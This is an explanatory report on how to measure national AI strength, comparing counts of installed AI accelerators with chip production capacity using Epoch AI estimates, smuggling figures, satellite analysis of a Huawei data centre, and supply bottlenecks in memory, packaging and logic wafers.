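# Installed AI chips versus chip production capacity as measures of national AI strength

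## Accelerators, chip factories and the idea of parity

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialised for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Examples include Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. A frontier AI project needs tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, so a country's supply largely determines how much AI it can build and run. Two ways to measure that supply are to count the accelerators the country already has and to count how many more it could make. The two counts can rank countries differently, which makes it harder for rival governments to find terms that would keep them level.

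Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that hardware is easier to track and control than the other ingredients of AI, which is a reason to count it rather than researchers or data. Anyone can copy data, algorithms or a trained model, and the original owner still has them. Accelerators are physical objects that only a few firms can make and that a seller can refuse to hand over. Large numbers of them fill buildings that draw a great deal of electricity. Sastry and colleagues also say that computing power is easy to measure, but this is a slight overstatement because of the problems with units described below.

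### What an accelerator consists of

The word "chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, which engineers call a die, or a finished device containing several dies. An accelerator is a finished device. Its core components are logic and memory, and packaging joins them.

The logic die does the computing. Its performance depends on how many arithmetic units fit on it, how fast they run and whether data reaches them in time. The manufacturing process, or node, determines how densely a factory can pack transistors onto the die. Competitive accelerators need an advanced node, roughly the 7-nanometre class or below. A single die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers now place several side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell, for instance, joins two large logic dies with eight stacks of memory, according to a comparison of Nvidia and Huawei by Epoch AI, a research organisation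 that tracks AI hardware.

Those stacks are high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Manufacturers make it by stacking dies of ordinary working memory (DRAM), which fits far more storage into the small space beside the logic die. The HBM holds the data and feeds it to the arithmetic units through thousands of very short, fine wires.

Ordinary circuit boards cannot carry wiring that dense. Advanced packaging instead places the logic dies and the HBM on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon that contains the wiring. The main version, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, is called CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate".

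Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of component costs for the accelerators of four large American designers in the last quarter of 2025, while packaging made up 15% and logic only 13%. A country with good logic factories but too little high-bandwidth memory has to make fewer accelerators or worse ones. Huawei seems to have chosen the latter for the Ascend 950PR, one of its 2026 models, which probably uses a slower and more plentiful kind of memory.

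### Who makes them and who owns them

Nvidia designs accelerators and has other companies manufacture them. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that designing a cutting-edge chip takes a year or longer at companies with tens of thousands of employees. The designer sends files describing the chip's physical layout to a fabrication plant, or fab, which builds the circuits on silicon wafers 300 millimetres across and then cuts the wafers into dies. Some dies are defective, and the share that work is called the yield.

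Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists the firms that manufacture its products. TSMC and Samsung produce the wafers, and SK hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory. Nvidia uses CoWoS technology for packaging, and contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the final products. Nvidia says its supply chain is mainly in Asia, though it is expanding into the United States and Latin America.

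Google, Amazon and AMD also design accelerators and rely on TSMC to make them. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), nearly the entire world supply passes through TSMC. Huawei is the main exception. US export controls restricted its access to TSMC, and it now depends on a separate manufacturing chain in which the Chinese firm SMIC is the main fab. Supply is even more concentrated further upstream, where a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

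The owners are yet another set of companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70% of the world's AI computing power to five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), and about a quarter to Google alone. The best-known AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent almost all the computing power they use from these firms and other cloud companies. So an OpenAI model may run on an accelerator designed by Nvidia, fabricated by TSMC in Taiwan, fitted with South Korean memory and owned by Microsoft. Calling that accelerator "American" is reasonable enough, but it means choosing which of these facts should count.

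### Stock and flow

Two towns with bicycles can illustrate the difference between installed chips and production capacity. Alton has 10,000 bicycles and no factory. Brook has 2,000 bicycles and a factory. The factory can weld 6,000 frames a year but can buy wheels for only 4,000 bicycles, so it can make at most 4,000. Last year it made 3,000 because it used the remaining wheels for handcarts. Measured by the number of bicycles, Alton is five times as strong. Brook would draw level in two years if it stopped making handcarts and kept every bicycle it made, but it would never catch up if it sold them all to Alton.

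Economists call the bicycles in a town on a given day a stock and the bicycles a factory makes in a year a flow. A country's *installed stock* is all the accelerators it has in working order at a given date. *Production capacity* is the most accelerators that existing factories could make in a period. The scarcest component sets this limit, as the wheels do for bicycles. *Output* is the number the factories actually make, which may be lower. *Latent capacity* is capacity that could make accelerators but stands idle, still lacks some equipment or is used for something else, like the wheels on Brook's handcarts.

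The chip industry has a great deal of capacity that could be switched to AI chips, but most of it is for making logic dies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. The rest went largely into smartphones, PCs and networking equipment. The same four designers took nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second half of 2025, and some 80–85% of CoWoS packaging after TSMC expanded its capacity (another Epoch AI estimate puts the packaging share above 90% for the year). If a government ordered its fabs to make AI logic dies instead of phone processors, most of the additional dies would go unused until more memory was available.

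Capacity can also shift away from AI memory. After delays with its newest generation of HBM in 2026, SK hynix moved some of its production to ordinary DRAM, according to the market research firm TrendForce, cited by Kwon (2026) in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* for the Korean outlet iNews24. Those lines could presumably return to making HBM, so they are latent capacity that a count of HBM output would miss.

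The difference between installed chips and production capacity matters in practice because stocks change quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power new accelerators add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024.

### A common unit, and what it leaves out

Accelerators differ so much that a simple headcount means little. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a model that began shipping in 2022. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, base it on peak 8-bit operations per second, that is, on the most calculations an accelerator can perform each second with numbers eight binary digits long. The conversion is a multiplication:

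H100-equivalents = number of accelerators × (peak rate of that model ÷ peak rate of an H100)

Amazon's Trainium2 has about two-thirds of the H100's peak rate, so 1.5 million of them come to roughly one million H100-equivalents. It takes about sixteen of Google's old TPU v3 chips to match one H100.

The choice of specification can affect the total. In its comparison of Huawei and Nvidia, Epoch AI converts accelerators by total processing power, which may give a different total from one based on 8-bit operations. Two national figures are directly comparable only if they use the same measure.

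A deeper problem is that either version describes the peak speed of the arithmetic units, which often have to wait for memory. When a language model writes an answer, the accelerator has to read the model's stored parameters over and over, so the speed of its memory can matter more than the speed of its arithmetic. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about half the arithmetic performance of an H100 but similar memory bandwidth, so it can move data in and out of memory about as fast. Counting it as half an H100-equivalent may well understate its performance when writing answers.

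Software has the opposite effect. Epoch AI notes that the choice of software for running a model can change real performance more than tenfold on identical hardware. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend accelerators, the training run failed even though Huawei sent in its own engineers, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI judges that software currently matters more, and that Huawei's accelerators probably deliver less in practice than their H100-equivalents suggest. That seems right for training, but it is harder to be sure about running finished models.

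This question extends beyond Huawei. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The faster figure comes from an index that also includes memory and the links between accelerators. Such a wide gap between two reasonable measures in a single year is reason for caution. The H100-equivalent is good enough to establish that one country has ten times as much computing power as another. It is much less reliable for deciding whether two countries are level, which is what an agreement would use it for.

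### What parity means

Parity is an agreed condition in which rival states count as equal, or as standing in a fixed ratio. Because it depends on agreement, two countries can have parity with very different numbers of accelerators, and they do not have it merely because their numbers match. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, set the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan at a ratio of 5:5:3. Such a treaty needs a unit and a list of what counts. Tonnage was the unit for battleships, and H100-equivalents could perhaps be the unit for AI, despite the flaws just described. The treaty would still have to specify whether to count only accelerators or chip factories as well.

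A state that is ahead would accept parity mainly because it fears that its lead will not last. Suppose one country leads today and expects a rival to overtake it within five years. The rival could break any bargain they make now once it is stronger, and it has no convincing way to promise that it won't (political scientists call this a commitment problem). The leader then has a reason to act early, by cutting off the rival's supplies or in the worst case by force, and to refuse any deal that leaves the rival free to keep growing. Parity that both sides can check would relieve some of that pressure, since neither would expect to fall far behind, but only if the quantity they keep equal today is the one that determines who is ahead later.

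That is far from obvious with accelerators. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, but most of the factories that make the chips are in Taiwan and South Korea. Epoch AI, working from customs records, finds that 72% of total AI computing power since 2022 ended up in the United States. TSMC does most of its work in Taiwan. SK hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, took 50% and 33% of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures Kwon quotes from the research firm Counterpoint. For the broader chip industry, OECD's *The chip landscape* gives Taiwan nearly twice the American capacity for advanced logic as of September 2025, and South Korea nearly twice the Chinese capacity for standard memory. The OECD counts everything below 20 nanometres as advanced, so the logic figure includes many lines that could not make a competitive accelerator.

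A treaty that counted only accelerators would put the United States far ahead and give Taiwan and South Korea little weight. Counting factories by location would move those two to the top. The right measure for an agreement depends first on how quickly production capacity can add to the stock of accelerators. If it takes years to get from a decision at a factory to accelerators running in a data centre, other governments have time to notice and respond, and counting accelerators may be enough. If it takes months, two states could be level when they sign and badly unequal soon afterwards. The choice also depends on whether capacity should count toward parity before it has produced anything. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran took a similar approach by limiting the centrifuges that enrich uranium as well as the enriched uranium itself.

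## Counting the accelerators already installed

No official register of the world's accelerators exists, so researchers estimate the installed stock from sellers' accounts, buyers' accounts, customs records and the buildings that house the machines. Most public figures come from Epoch AI, which has built a separate dataset for each of these sources. The resulting estimates of China's share of AI computing power range from about 5% to about 15%. Much of that spread arises because researchers counted different things.

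### From revenue to chips

Nvidia rarely discloses how many accelerators it sells, but it reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI takes the revenue of Nvidia's "Compute" business, which leaves out most networking equipment, and splits it among chip models using the company's comments to investors. It then divides by an estimated average price:

accelerators sold = compute revenue × that model's share of revenue ÷ average price

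In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion. Roughly 80% came from the H100 and the closely related H200. At perhaps $28,000 each, that is about 2.9 million accelerators. The price is the weak point of this estimate, because Epoch AI considers anything from $25,000 to $32,000 plausible for 2024, and that range alone gives totals from 2.6 to 3.3 million.

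Press and analyst reports of H100 prices ranged from $20,000 to $40,000. Some covered complete servers, not just accelerators. In one cost breakdown, an eight-GPU server cost 38% more than its GPUs alone. Epoch AI thinks the average effect on Nvidia's revenue is much smaller, because other companies, such as Dell, assemble most of the servers. It widens its price ranges to account for this.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later gave totals that can be used to check Epoch AI's model. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped four million Hopper-generation accelerators (the H100 and H200) and three million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. The model's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The combined number of chips is nearly right, but each Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the model underestimates total computing power by around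 7%. That is a good result for a method that starts from quarterly accounts.

The evidence for other companies is more mixed. Amazon disclosed its Trainium2 volumes directly. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements, and the price of each TPU from the cost of components plus Broadcom's margin. The numbers are least reliable for Huawei, the company that matters most to China's domestic supply, because Epoch AI only combines the estimates of outside analysts.

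This method gives a world total for each model but doesn't show who has the accelerators or where they are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* provides estimates going back to 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers. World capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, so leaving out older chips matters little. A running total of sales also includes accelerators that have since failed or gone out of use.

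### From chips to owners

To divide the total among companies, Epoch AI starts with another Nvidia disclosure, that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. It then splits that half using analysts' estimates. These imply that, through 2024, Microsoft accounted for about 21% of data-centre revenue, Meta for 11%, and Amazon and Google for 8% each.

Epoch AI then compares these shares with what the companies say they spend on buildings and equipment. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of that spending during an AI building boom. That seemed wrong, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. It assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to the companies that designed them and puts the rest in a large "Other" category, for which it has no full breakdown.

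China's stock is easier to estimate in one respect, because Nvidia made special models for the Chinese market (the A800, the H800 and later the H20) after the US government restricted exports in October 2022. Revenue from those models is therefore revenue from China. Epoch AI adds Nvidia's earlier sales to China, AMD's sales there and every Huawei Ascend chip, since it has found no evidence that Huawei sells many abroad. By this count, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a share that Epoch AI says has fallen over time. The figure leaves out smuggled accelerators and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

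Spending would be a poorer measure of installed computing power than H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the US ban of April 2025, but they added up to only about 220,000 H100-equivalents because Nvidia had heavily cut the H20's performance to comply with export rules. At $25,000 each, the same money would have bought about 700,000 H100s.

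### Following the shipments

Customs records can show where accelerators went, regardless of who paid for them. Epoch AI's chip imports explorer, launched in October 2026, combines customs data from around the world with data on domestic production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share of computing power since 2022 at about 10%, including its own chips, compared with 72% for the United States.

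Trade statistics are poorly suited to counting installed accelerators. The United States reported importing only $40 billion of chips in 2023, or 3% of world chip imports, according to *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Those imports and domestic production together account for only about half of the chips the country consumes. The rest presumably arrive inside finished products. Most accelerators are also shipped this way, inside servers.

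Counting computers instead of chips includes many machines without accelerators. It also doesn't show where the machines end up. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up 366% from a year earlier. Malaysia could have been building AI data centres, or it could have become a transit point for shipments to China.

Comparing two countries' records of the same trade gives a better clue about smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers have more reason to hide cargo from Malaysian officials than from Chinese ones, because China does not forbid the sale of chips that the United States restricts. A count based on customs records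 may well include some smuggled accelerators that the ownership count leaves out.

### Finding the data centres

The remaining method is to look for the machines themselves. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses company announcements, supercomputer rankings and other public sources to identify about 500 systems from 2019 onwards, each with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. As of March 2025, the American systems in the dataset had a combined 850,000 H100-equivalents, the Chinese systems 110,000 and the EU systems 50,000.

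These are far from national totals. Pilz and colleagues compared their data with estimates of chip production and concluded that they had found only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Coverage is also uneven. The dataset includes about half of Meta's computing power and none of Apple's, and it probably captures a larger share of government-owned computing power than of company-owned. Pilz and colleagues still think the split between countries is reliable, because they could check it against other data. But China's share of the dataset rises to about 40% at the start of 2022 and then falls, and they could not tell whether its actual share did the same. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese systems in Epoch AI's data as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

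Very large sites are harder to miss. By July 2026, Epoch AI's list of major AI data centres had more than 60 entries, some still under construction. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) puts their combined capacity at about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the computing power deployed worldwide. Three of the sites were in China.

One of China's largest data centers is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its computing power mainly from satellite photographs. They started with the cooling equipment on the roofs, because AI servers give off a lot of heat. One of the three zones had very little cooling, so it was unlikely to house AI chips. The other two had four finished buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.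 Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reduces this to 216 megawatts, based on a reported rack occupancy of about 76%.

The next step was to find out which buildings were running. One photograph showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fan blades had coloured ghost images around them because they were moving when the satellite took the picture. By August 2026, three buildings totalling about 170 megawatts showed signs of operation.

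Satellite images don't show which chips are inside a building, so Cottier and Bye assumed that each one contained the chips Huawei was selling about four months before it opened. They estimated that the buildings held 105,000 Ascend 910C accelerators, each worth about 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of the older 910B. The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times that computing capacity.

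The upper end of that interval is almost four times the lower end, even for a single campus that researchers had studied closely. The estimate also depends on Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's sales, so it is less useful as an independent check on them. It is most convincing on size and timing, because the photographs leave little doubt that the site is large, grew in stages from June 2025 and is far smaller than the biggest American one. Inspectors or a register of chips could narrow the remaining uncertainty, if governments agreed to either.

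### Smuggled accelerators

Smuggling is the largest known gap in the ownership figures. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China in violation of US export controls by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch based this on estimates of the flow at both its source and its destination.

Epoch AI collected cases of accelerators allegedly leaving legitimate channels. The cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them make up nearly 90% of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. In the other, the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia could account for about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) also traces the ownership of a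 chip importer with $4.6 billion of purchases, and routes through universities and Southeast Asian middlemen.

Epoch AI then discounted these cases, since some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that the known cases represent between 10% and 80% of the total, most likely around 25%, a figure based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gave a median estimate of 530,000.

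Epoch AI also made an estimate from the buyers' end by multiplying the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists had found dozens of dealers, and Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150 for 2024. Sales per dealer are much less certain, ranging from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate was 700,000 chips after an allowance for buyers who bypass the dealers. Epoch AI combined this with its supply-end estimate, which it gave more weight because it rests on specific cases.

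The estimate depends mainly on the detection rate. Known cases would cover most of the trade if the rate were 80%, but only a small part of it if the rate were 10%. Epoch AI says the evidence is insufficient to tell which is closer. Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent. The newsletter ChinaTalk arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents by extending a 2024 estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from that same estimate.

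Even the median estimate is about a third of China's total computing power, though it is modest by American standards. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips and equates them with one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

### Why the figures for China differ

The three main estimates of China's share use different dates and definitions:

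| Source | Date | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | March 2025 | Systems found in public sources, by location; 10–20% of world capacity | about 15% | about 75% |
| Epoch AI, chip owners | End of 2025 | Accelerators sold, by owner; no smuggled chips or rented computing power | just over 5% | over 70% for the five largest owners alone |
| Epoch AI, chip imports | October 2026 | Computing power since 2022, by location; includes Chinese-made chips | about 10% | 72% |

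Part of the gap between 15% and the other two figures comes from different units. The 15% is based on 16-bit arithmetic. Pilz and colleagues also give totals in H100-equivalents, which give more weight to chips that run faster on 8-bit numbers. By that measure, China's 110,000 is at most 11% of the total, probably because many of the Chinese systems used accelerators that gain little or nothing from 8-bit arithmetic. The rest of the gap could easily be sampling error, since the dataset contains 10–20% of the world's capacity and a few extra Chinese systems can shift the shares noticeably.

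Smuggling probably explains much of the difference between 5% and 10%. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China, about 3% of the world's stock. Nvidia's revenue includes those accelerators, so the ownership dataset already counts them in the world total but credits them to owners outside China. Moving them to China raises its share to a little over 8%, or to between about 6.5% and 12.5% using the low and high ends of the smuggling estimate.

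The dates probably matter less. China's share by ownership was falling, so an earlier date helps explain the 15%, but the dates cannot explain why the October 2026 figure is higher than the one from the end of 2025. Foreign companies' accelerators in China may add to the count by location, though nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much.

The best estimate seems to be that about 8–10% of the world's accelerators are physically in China. Even if China's share were 15%, the U.S. share would be about five times as large.

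### Owning, hosting and using

A company in one country can own an accelerator that is installed in a second and used by customers in a third. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, built AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and planned to take the models home. Fortune (2025), relaying a Wall Street Journal story, said that Malaysia's government was looking into it. The trip wasn't strictly necessary, since a company can build a data centre anywhere and use it remotely, as the researcher Lennart Heim pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*.

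US export controls generally allow Chinese developers to rent accelerators abroad, provided the customer and the purpose are not on a prohibited list. Accelerators that a Chinese developer rents in Malaysia count toward Malaysia by location and toward the cloud company's home country by ownership. Neither method counts them toward China, and the smuggling estimate also excludes them. All three figures in the table could understate the computing power available to Chinese developers, by an amount that none of these datasets measures.

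American companies create the opposite problem when they put data centres abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* treats this trend as a security risk because rivals may come to see the sites as targets. The similar figures of 70% for the five big American owners and 72% for the United States measure different things. The first includes those companies' accelerators in other countries, and the second includes accelerators in the United States that belong to anyone else.

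Use is the hardest of these to measure, because companies seldom reveal how they divide up their machines. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates it for five American developers from their disclosures of electrical power where those exist, and otherwise from financial filings and analysts' figures. OpenAI, which has disclosed the most, reported about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the 2025 figure to 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

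By the same estimates, Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic 1.2 million. OpenAI probably used more computing power than all Chinese companies together legally owned, which was roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. All five developers together used about 6 million, a little over a quarter of the world's stock. The rest did other work, such as serving cloud customers and running the owners' other products. A government that needed computing power quickly could presumably redirect some of the rest to a frontier project, so current use is a poor guide to what a country could do with its accelerators.

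### Delivered but not running

The sales figures count accelerators when the seller delivers them, but the accelerators cannot do any work until they have a building, power, cooling and a network. At Horinger, for example, one of the four AI buildings looked almost finished from above in June 2026, and local officials recorded its completion in September. Epoch AI allowed three months for installing the servers, so it did not expect the building to be running until late December.

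Politics can also delay accelerators. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a November 2026 Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. They were waiting to go to mainland China, where the government had allowed some H200 imports but had not approved them on a large scale. UN trade data treat Hong Kong and the mainland as separate places, so whether these accelerators count as having arrived in China depends on which records are used.

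An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the stockpile amounts to some 600,000 H100-equivalents. That equals about half of the AI computing power Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025. A count of deliveries includes the stockpile, but a count of running accelerators excludes it.

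## Counting the capacity to make accelerators

The scarcest component limits production capacity, and for accelerators it can be logic dies, HBM stacks or places on a packaging line. A count therefore has to cover all three and take the lowest result:

accelerators per month = min(good logic dies ÷ dies per package, good HBM stacks ÷ stacks per package, packaging slots) × packaging yield

Here "min" means the smallest number in the brackets, and a packaging slot is room on the line for one accelerator. Suppose a country has 100,000 good logic dies, 240,000 good HBM stacks and 40,000 packaging slots each month, and each accelerator uses two logic dies and eight stacks. The logic dies are enough for 50,000 accelerators and the packaging slots for 40,000, but the HBM stacks for only 30,000. If 98% of the packages work, the country makes 29,400 accelerators a month and has 40,000 logic dies left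 over, so another logic fab would not increase its accelerator output.

Packaging yield applies to the whole result because a failed package ruins the good dies and memory already inside it. A bad logic die wastes much less, since manufacturers test the dies before packaging them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the yield at 95–99% for the mature version of CoWoS and somewhat lower for the version used in Nvidia's Blackwell. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reports that CoWoS yields were above 98% by May 2026. Packaging losses now have little effect on the total, although losses of logic dies can have an enormous one.

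### From wafers to accelerators

The usual measure of a fab's capacity is wafer starts per month, the number of silicon wafers that enter its production line. Converting wafer starts into accelerators requires knowing how many dies fit on a wafer, what share of them work and how many go into each package.

A wafer 300 millimetres across has an area of about 70,700 mm². On paper that is enough for 88 large dies of 800 mm² each. But dies are rectangular and wafers are round, so some of the silicon at the edge goes to waste. A common approximation is:

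dies per wafer ≈ (wafer area ÷ die area) − (wafer circumference ÷ √(2 × die area))

For an 800 mm² die, this gives 88 − 24, or about 65 dies per wafer after rounding. If 70% of them work, a fab that starts 1,000 wafers a month gets 45,500 good dies a month. At two dies per package, that is enough for about 270,000 accelerators a year. If only 12% work, it is enough for about 47,000.

A yield of 12% may sound like the result of a broken factory, but a fab that makes phone chips successfully could get it on dies this large. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, and a large die is more likely to catch one. If the average number of defects per square millimetre is D, the chance that a die of area A has none is:

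yield = exp(−A × D)

Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia uses the example of the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone chip with an area of 137 mm². If 70% of these chips work, then exp(−137 × D) = 0.70, where D is the number of defects per mm². D is therefore about 0.0026, or one defect for every 384 mm² of silicon. An 800 mm² die from the same production line would have an average of 2.1 defects, so only about one in eight would work (exp(−2.1) ≈ 0.12). More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so Epoch AI estimates that the line could make about 30 times as many working phone chips as working large dies.

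The 70% is Epoch AI's assumption, not a measured yield. The formula also somewhat underestimates yield, because it treats every defect as fatal. Designers of large AI dies include spare arithmetic units, so they can switch off a faulty one and still sell the die. The general point still holds. After taking apart a newer Huawei phone chip, analysts at the research firm TechInsights similarly concluded in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that its manufacturing process works for phones but would have low yields on the much larger dies that data centres need.

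The larger figure of 270,000 accelerators also depends on the other two inputs, HBM and packaging. With eight HBM stacks each, as in Blackwell, these accelerators would need about 2.2 million stacks a year. Epoch AI estimates the size of a package by adding up the areas of its dies and memory stacks, counting each stack as 11 millimetres square. Two 800 mm² dies and eight stacks come to nearly 2,600 mm², so about 14 packages fit on a 300-millimetre packaging wafer. Every 1,000 logic wafers therefore need about 1,600 packaging wafers.

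Epoch AI estimates that in 2025, 1,000 wafer starts a month were only about 0.3% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers, but packaging the resulting accelerators would have taken 3% of all CoWoS capacity. With 288 gigabytes of memory each, as in Nvidia's B300, the accelerators would have used over 3% of the world's HBM, at roughly $15 a gigabyte.

### Estimating the world's supply

Those shares come from Epoch AI's chip components dataset, which covers each quarter of 2024 and 2025. It estimates the world supply of logic wafers, HBM and CoWoS packaging, and how much of each component that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used. A count of accelerators cannot show where the shortages are because, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, two models can differ greatly in die size, memory, packaging and yield.

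To estimate capacity for logic chips, Epoch AI starts with TSMC's revenue from each manufacturing node. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.0 billion from 3-nanometre wafers, which is 400,000 wafers at about $20,000 each. TSMC has around 90% of world capacity at these nodes, so the world total is about 445,000. The same calculation gives 640,000 wafers worldwide for the 5-nanometre family. Together, the two quarterly totals equal about 360,000 wafers a month. The research firm SemiAnalysis put TSMC's 3-nanometre shipments that quarter at 385,000 wafers, slightly below the 400,000 calculated from revenue.

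This method measures output, which can be well below capacity. In early 2025 TSMC was using only about 70% of its 3-nanometre capacity, according to the Center for a New American Security's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). An estimate based on revenue would have missed the idle 30%, which matters to a government worried about how fast a rival could expand.

TSMC doesn't disclose its CoWoS packaging capacity, so Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates for the end of each year and assumes steady growth in between. Analysts put capacity at 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a year later.

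HBM is even harder to count. Epoch AI estimates the size of the world market by dividing one manufacturer's HBM revenue by its estimated market share, then checks the results against annual totals of $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. Measuring memory in dollars is convenient because companies report revenue, but it makes a rise in prices look like a rise in output. An agreement that limited HBM would have to count stacks or gigabytes.

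To estimate how much logic, memory and packaging the four designers used, Epoch AI multiplies the number of accelerators of each model by the amount each one needs, and adds an allowance for yield. It counts the components in the quarter when factories used them, usually two or three months before the sale. It also includes unsold accelerators, because making them used up components too. When the US government blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s, which Epoch AI converts to 600,000–700,000 accelerators.

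Epoch AI's estimates agree fairly well with those of other analysts. For 2024, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers, while JP Morgan estimates 192,000. For Google in 2025, Epoch AI estimates 81,000 wafers, compared with 80,000 from Global Semi Research and 96,000 from JP Morgan, whose total may include wafers for accelerators that Broadcom helped design for other customers. This agreement is reassuring, but less so than if the estimates were fully independent, because Epoch AI takes some of its supply figures from the same industry analysts that it uses as a check.

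### How the bottleneck moved

Packaging was the first serious constraint. CNAS traces the shortage to 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release set off a rush for accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% of CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC was expanding capacity quickly, and the designers' share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025.

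Memory became the tighter limit as packaging constraints eased. The four designers used about two-thirds of the world's HBM throughout 2024 and 97% of it in the last quarter of 2025. One reason was that each new accelerator needed more memory. The H100 has 80 gigabytes, the H200 has 141 and the B300 has 288. Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled in a year, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the world market only doubled. The other reason was that US export controls shut most Chinese buyers out of the market from December 2024, which left more for American companies.

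Advanced logic was easier to get in those years because, as Epoch AI explains, AI companies could outbid phone and computer makers for wafers instead of waiting for new factories. That has become harder. CNAS reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which make Nvidia's Rubin and Google's TPU v7, have run near or above 100% of planned capacity since late 2025, partly because the company has delayed maintenance. TSMC expected demand for AI accelerator wafers to grow 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*.

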